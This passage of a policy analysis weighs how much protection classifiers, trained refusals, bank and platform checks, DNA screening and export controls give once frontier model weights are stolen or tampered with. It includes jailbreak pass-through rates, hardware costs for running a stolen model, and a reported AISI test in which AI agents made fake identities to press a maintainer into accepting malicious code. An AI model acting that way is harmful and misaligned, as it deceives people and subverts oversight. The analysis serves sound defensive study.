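which comes to 6.25% after four weeks, or 625 machines out of 10,000. In the meantime, the published fix shows attackers which part of the program was faulty. ExploitBench, on which Mythos 5 did well, gives the model both the vulnerable program and its patch, so a high score is partly evidence of how quickly a stolen copy could turn a published repair into an attack.

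The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days. Many would find this hard because a hurried update can break other software, and older industrial equipment may be impossible to patch. The NCSC recommends replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or taking them offline, and treating them as possibly compromised until then. Patching also has to continue, because new code brings new flaws.

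### Fraud checks at banks and platforms

A model can write a convincing message from a supplier, a relative or a lover, but most frauds pay only when money reaches an account the criminal can use. Banks can intervene at that point. They ask for proof of identity when someone opens an account, require a second proof at login or for a risky payment, and compare each payment with the customer's usual behaviour. Some also compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. A bank may hold an unusually large transfer to a new recipient and telephone the customer.

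These checks work best when the criminal tries to take the money without the customer's help. A customer who has been deceived into making the payment will enter the security code, confirm the recipient and perhaps assure the bank that the payment is legitimate. A model that can hold a long conversation may coach the victim through each step.

Fraudsters who need many bank accounts have to recruit people to open them or obtain enough identity documents to pass as other people. A stolen model doesn't supply genuine documents or a working account, though it may help fraudsters forge documents and answer the bank's questions.

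Online platforms can limit how many accounts a person opens, require a telephone number or identity document, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These checks are less reliable where signing up is easy. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that during AISI's testing in the summer of 2026, AI agents created fake online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which a person rejected.

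A platform's checks also offer little protection when its owner is the fraudster. The studio behind the dating apps with invented members took payments that its customers intended to make, so they would have looked like ordinary purchases to a bank. Anthropic could alert the app stores when it banned the studio. If the studio had used a stolen copy of the model, the stores and payment companies would have had to discover the fraud from complaints or their own investigations.

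### The hardware needed to run a stolen model

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, gives an idea of the hardware a stolen frontier model might need. It has about 2.8 trillion weights, in a file of about 1.56 terabytes according to Callahan, or 1.4 terabytes according to Park (2026) in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. Both articles are from the news site Forkast and appear to be machine-written.

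The file size in bytes is the number of weights, P, times the number of bits used for each, b, divided by eight:

S = P·b/8.

At four bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The larger figure works out to about 4.5 bits per weight, perhaps because the file stores some weights at higher precision.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because different tokens need different weights and the software has to keep all of them within reach. The chips also need working memory for the text the model is processing, which grows with the length of the conversation and the number of conversations at once. If that adds a share a to the file size, and each chip has memory M, the number of chips is

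N = S(1 + a)/M, rounded up.

The table uses the larger file size and a = 0.2, so the chips must hold 1,872 gigabytes. Accelerators commonly come in servers of eight, so a customer would probably rent more chips than the minimum. The rental prices are assumed round figures, and real prices vary with provider and demand.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Chips rented | Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days |
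|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 24 | 24 | $2.50 | $60 | $43,200 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 14 | 16 | $3.50 | $56 | $40,320 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 | $6.00 | $48 | $34,560 |

A bill of $35,000 to $43,000 a month would put off a hobbyist or most lone fraudsters, but not a state or a successful extortion group. A single attack would cost much less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and using eight B300s for that long would cost about $740, if a stolen model of K3's size worked as quickly on them as Astra did. Several attacks could also share the server. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, and a much larger model would need proportionally more chips.

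The hardware limit also depends on how the developer stored the weights. At 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 5.6 terabytes and would need 24 B300s instead of seven. But a thief can compress the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At two bits, three B300s would be enough, though the loss would probably be much greater. Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one would reduce the hardware cost further, but the smaller model would also be less capable.

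Someone without enough accelerators can keep part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. That speed may be acceptable for writing a few fraudulent e-mails, but it is a serious handicap in a long attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would take about 85 days on a machine that processed ten tokens a second, giving a security team many more chances to notice the attack.

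Newer chips are also reducing this limit. A B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so K3 needs seven B300s instead of 24 H100s. A thief can keep the weights until suitable hardware becomes affordable, although other models will have improved by then.

### Cloud checks and export controls

A thief who doesn't own enough accelerators may try to rent them. A cloud company can check the customer's identity and payment method before renting out the chips, and close the account if it learns of a crime. Its records may also help investigators. But an order for eight or 24 chips doesn't stand out, because many honest customers run large open-weight models on that much hardware.

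A cloud provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running unless it inspects the customer's data, which honest businesses would object to. Confidential computing, which can protect a developer's weights from the provider's staff, could also hide a stolen copy from them. People can evade customer checks with false identities, resellers and stolen credentials, as they can with developers' own accounts. The checks are most useful against people who have received a stolen copy but have neither their own hardware nor practice at hiding who they are.

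US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced accelerators to China, but enforcement is imperfect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted GB300 chips through Thailand, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was investigating, according to Callahan.

Even well-enforced chip controls would limit a country's ability to train frontier models more than its ability to run a stolen one. Training takes at least tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of a model like K3 fits on eight. A country that lacks the chips to develop such a model could easily have enough to run a stolen copy for its intelligence service.

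The controls matter more against a thief who wants to run many copies. A thousand copies on separate servers would need 8,000 B300s, which are much harder to smuggle or rent unnoticed than eight. Even developers can run short of chips, and Park reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026 because it didn't have enough accelerators. A shortage could therefore restrict a thief who wanted to attack thousands of networks at once or sell access to many people, but it would do little to stop a few carefully chosen attacks.

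## How much of the protection each layer supplies

Classifiers, trained refusals, account checks and DNA screening often stop the same attempt at misuse, so measuring each layer alone and adding up the results would count many attempts more than once. How much protection we credit to a layer also depends on which layers we count before it.

### Dividing the credit for stopped jailbreaks

In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of synthetic jailbreaks got past refusal training alone, and 4.4% got past refusal training and classifiers together. Of all attempts, then, refusal training stopped 14% and classifiers stopped another 81.6%.

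This calculation counts the refusals first. To count the classifiers first, we need to know how many attempts they would stop on a model with no refusal training. We can't get that number from the two percentages alone, but we can estimate it by assuming that getting past one layer doesn't change an attempt's chance of getting past the other. The classifiers let through 4.4 of the 86 attempts that got past the refusals, or 5.1%. On their own, they would therefore let through 5.1 of the original 100 attempts and stop 94.9. Refusals would then stop 14% of the remaining 5.1, or about 0.7.

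| Order of counting | Credit to refusals | Credit to classifiers | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals first | 14 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Classifiers first | 0.7 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| Average of both orders | 7.4 | 88.2 | 95.6 |

Averaging over every possible order is a standard way to divide credit in game theory, where it is called the Shapley value. Here it gives refusals about 7 of the stopped attempts and classifiers about 88. Simply adding what each layer can do alone would give 14 + 94.9 = 108.9 stopped attempts out of 100. If r and c are the shares that refusals and classifiers stop alone, the correct total under independence is

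r + c − rc = 0.14 + 0.949 − 0.133 = 0.956.

The term rc is the overlap, about 13 attempts that either layer would have stopped without the other.

The two layers may not be independent, because both can easily detect an openly dangerous request and a well-disguised one may get past both. But the conclusion doesn't depend on independence. If refusals stop x attempts that classifiers would miss, x must lie between 0 and 14, so the refusals' average credit, (14 + x)/2, lies between 7 and 14. The classifiers' average credit is therefore at least 81.6.

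A bigger limitation is that the jailbreaks were synthetic, though the study's smaller sample of human-written prompts gave a similar result. For every 100 of those prompts that would otherwise have worked, refusals stopped about 6 and classifiers about 90, using the same averaging.

The average is useful for judging each layer's general contribution, but a thief removes the layers in a fixed order. Copying the weights leaves the classifiers behind, so 81.6 more attempts succeed. Tampering can then remove the refusals, which lets the remaining 14 through. The 0.7 figure would matter only if a developer put a model without refusal training behind its classifiers.

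### Ordinary harmful requests

When people make harmful requests without a jailbreak, most of the protection comes from the model itself rather than from the extra classifiers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and only Fable 5 had the extra classifiers, but both gave harmless responses to about 97% of such requests.

| Out of 100 attempts | Synthetic jailbreaks, 2025 | Ordinary harmful requests, 2026 |
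|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the developer's service | 95.6 | About 97 |
| Stopped by an unaltered stolen copy | 14 | About 97 |
| Stopped after the thief removes all refusals | 0 | Not measured, probably few |

The 0 follows from the test's design, because the test used only prompts that had already worked on a helpful-only model. The two columns also describe different models. Some of the 97 harmless responses may not be due to refusal training, because even a model without it can misunderstand a request or give a harmless answer.

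The protection in the right-hand column lasts only until somebody successfully edits the weights, as the tests on open-weight Llama models showed.

A developer's choice of test can therefore make theft look almost harmless or disastrous. Suppose one in 20 harmful requests to a service is a jailbreak and the figures in the table apply. Copying the weights would reduce the number of harmful requests stopped per 100 from about 97 to 93, so an unaltered copy would seem to keep nearly all the protection. But this tally counts a careless question about drugs the same as a serious attempt to make a weapon. People who work to find a jailbreak are probably more likely to act on the answer, so the few requests that the classifiers stop may account for much of the danger.

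### Checks that come after the model

The order in which safeguards are counted matters just as much for checks outside the model. Suppose that 100 attempts to make a weapon would succeed without any safeguards, that a developer's safeguards alone would stop 95% of them, and that screening by DNA suppliers alone would stop 90%. If the two act independently, an average of 0.5 attempts would succeed. Counting the developer's safeguards first credits DNA screening with stopping only 4.5 attempts, compared with 90 if screening is counted first.

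After someone steals the model and successfully tampers with it, the same DNA screening stops 90 attempts and lets 10 through, 20 times as many as before. A government that valued the screening by the 4.5 attempts it stopped before the theft would badly underestimate its protection afterward.

Both examples hold only if one layer keeps working when another fails, which isn't always the case. In the contractor incident that The Next Web reported, one setting disabled both Anthropic's biological classifiers and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Theft is more extreme because it removes every server-side layer at once.

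### Protection by field

No published experiment measures all the layers together, so the table relies on separate tests and cases. "Main layer" is a judgement about which protection does most to stop a person trying to get past it.

| Field | Main layer before theft | What remains after copying | What remains after tampering | Outside checks that still stand | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
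| Biology and chemistry | Blocking classifiers, with exceptions for vetted users | Trained refusals and any gaps from data filtering | The gaps, until the holder supplies or teaches what is missing | Laboratory skill, controls on materials, DNA screening | Good on blocked questions, weak on what people can do with the answers |
| Cyber | Blocking classifiers with a weaker fallback model, and vetted access | Refusals of most openly malicious requests, but few where defenders ask for the same help | Little or nothing | Patching, segmentation, login checks, security teams | Good on capability, but from simulated networks where nobody responded |
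| Fraud | Trained refusals, account monitoring and bans | Refusals of open requests, but not of innocent-looking pieces | Little or nothing | Bank checks and limits on platform accounts | Weak, mostly cases that developers chose to publish |
| Influence operations | Trained refusals, account monitoring and bans | Refusals of openly manipulative campaigns | Little or nothing | Platforms' checks for false or coordinated accounts | Fair on refusals, from simulated campaigns, and weak on real effects |

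In cyber, an unaltered copy of the model already gives a thief most of what the classifiers blocked. Protection against fraud and influence campaigns depends more on the model's refusals, so copying alone removes less of it and tampering removes more. Biology is the only field where much of the protection may remain after both copying and tampering, because the holder still needs materials and laboratory skill, which a state may already have.

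Records of real misuse can't establish how much a stolen frontier model would add. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable 5 was available to the public for less than three months of that period, and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so the low count doesn't show that the new classifiers deterred anyone.

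### What developers say about theft

Anthropic's most direct statement about theft is in its June 2026 system card, where it warned that a determined, well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. It did not think the risk of such access was higher than for other generally available models. It rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any of its previous models.

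That assessment had changed quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced actors produce new weapons of this kind. The only protection it listed for that threat was continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. Four months later, Anthropic thought that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could help such actors significantly. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. A report on that schedule can go out of date before the next one, as this change shows, although the proposal also asks for a system card with each new covered model.

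Even a small chance of theft can matter more than the classifiers' failure rate. Suppose an actor has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and removing every safeguard, and otherwise faces the safeguards from the 2025 test. The average number of successes per 100 attempts is

0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 14.

Ten of the 14 come from theft. Theft contributes more than ordinary jailbreaks once the chance of theft exceeds about 4.2%. Anthropic has not put a number on "significant chance", but the phrase suggests more than 4%. The calculation is crude because a persistent attacker would reuse any jailbreak that worked, but it shows why a classifier's success rate is a poor guide to the risk from a capable state.

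Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, updated the assessment and kept the risk from new weapons at low, with substantial uncertainty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current protections for weights to resist criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those insiders and states.

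The report lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the controls provide.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and thinks attackers may gain more from better models than defenders do. Stronger safeguards on the service, such as identity checks and defences against distillation, can also make stealing the weights more attractive by making it harder to get at the model in other ways.

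thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers it unacceptable that states remain out of scope, particularly because Anthropic now has an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only within the company. The classifiers on its public service do nothing to protect a model that the public can't use, so keeping outsiders from misusing Model 2 depends mainly on the security of its weights. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry ask for more than it currently achieves. They say that theft of weights should cause no significant increase in catastrophic risk, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

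The August report also estimates the risk that remains. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each actor a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make a new biological weapon of catastrophic potential, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It puts the chance that a finished weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. thezvi quotes overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten actors.

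These figures help show why it matters who gets a stolen copy. On the highest estimates, ten actors create a total risk of about 2% per decade. If one of them stole a model that doubled its chance of success, the total would rise to about 2.2%, or to about 4% if all ten got the model. But thezvi considers several of Anthropic's inputs much too low, and the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. The calculation is therefore better for comparing cases than for predicting the risk.

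Other developers give similar reasons for tightening weight security as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warns that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous capability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required stronger security for models at its "high" risk level to stop anyone from bypassing the company's other controls by stealing the model. Both frameworks treat weight security as a condition for the other safeguards to work, which is another reason not to count it as a separate layer with its own share of the protection.

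### How much a thief gains over open models

Stealing a closed model adds little if anyone can download an equally capable one. A post on ai.rud.is claims this is already the case, with GLM 5.3 openly available and as capable as Mythos 5. The post cites no test comparing the two.

Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, completed AISI's simulated corporate network far less often than Mythos 5 did, which suggests that a gap remained in the summer of 2026. GLM 5.3 may do better than K3, but it would need to be tested. If AISI's estimate of the gap is right, a single theft gives a head start of only a few months. A thief with lasting access to the developer's network, however, could renew that advantage by taking each new model.

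In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic similarly says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. It argues that testing should determine whether open models increase risk, but worries that biology may favour attackers, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. A few months' delay would therefore help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, where they can use the time to repair software.

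Comparable open models reduce the risk that a theft adds, but not the overall risk. Anthropic's February report distinguishes marginal risk, which a company adds to what other developers' models already pose, from absolute risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. Once an open model matches a stolen one, the theft gives the thief no advantage, but many more people have the capability and nobody can withdraw it.

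The argument that stolen weights add little to what open models offer is strongest for fraud and influence campaigns, because freely available models can already write convincing messages. It is weaker for advanced hacking, where open models still trail frontier models in tests. In biology, there is too little public evidence to say how much a stolen Mythos 5 would help an expert team.
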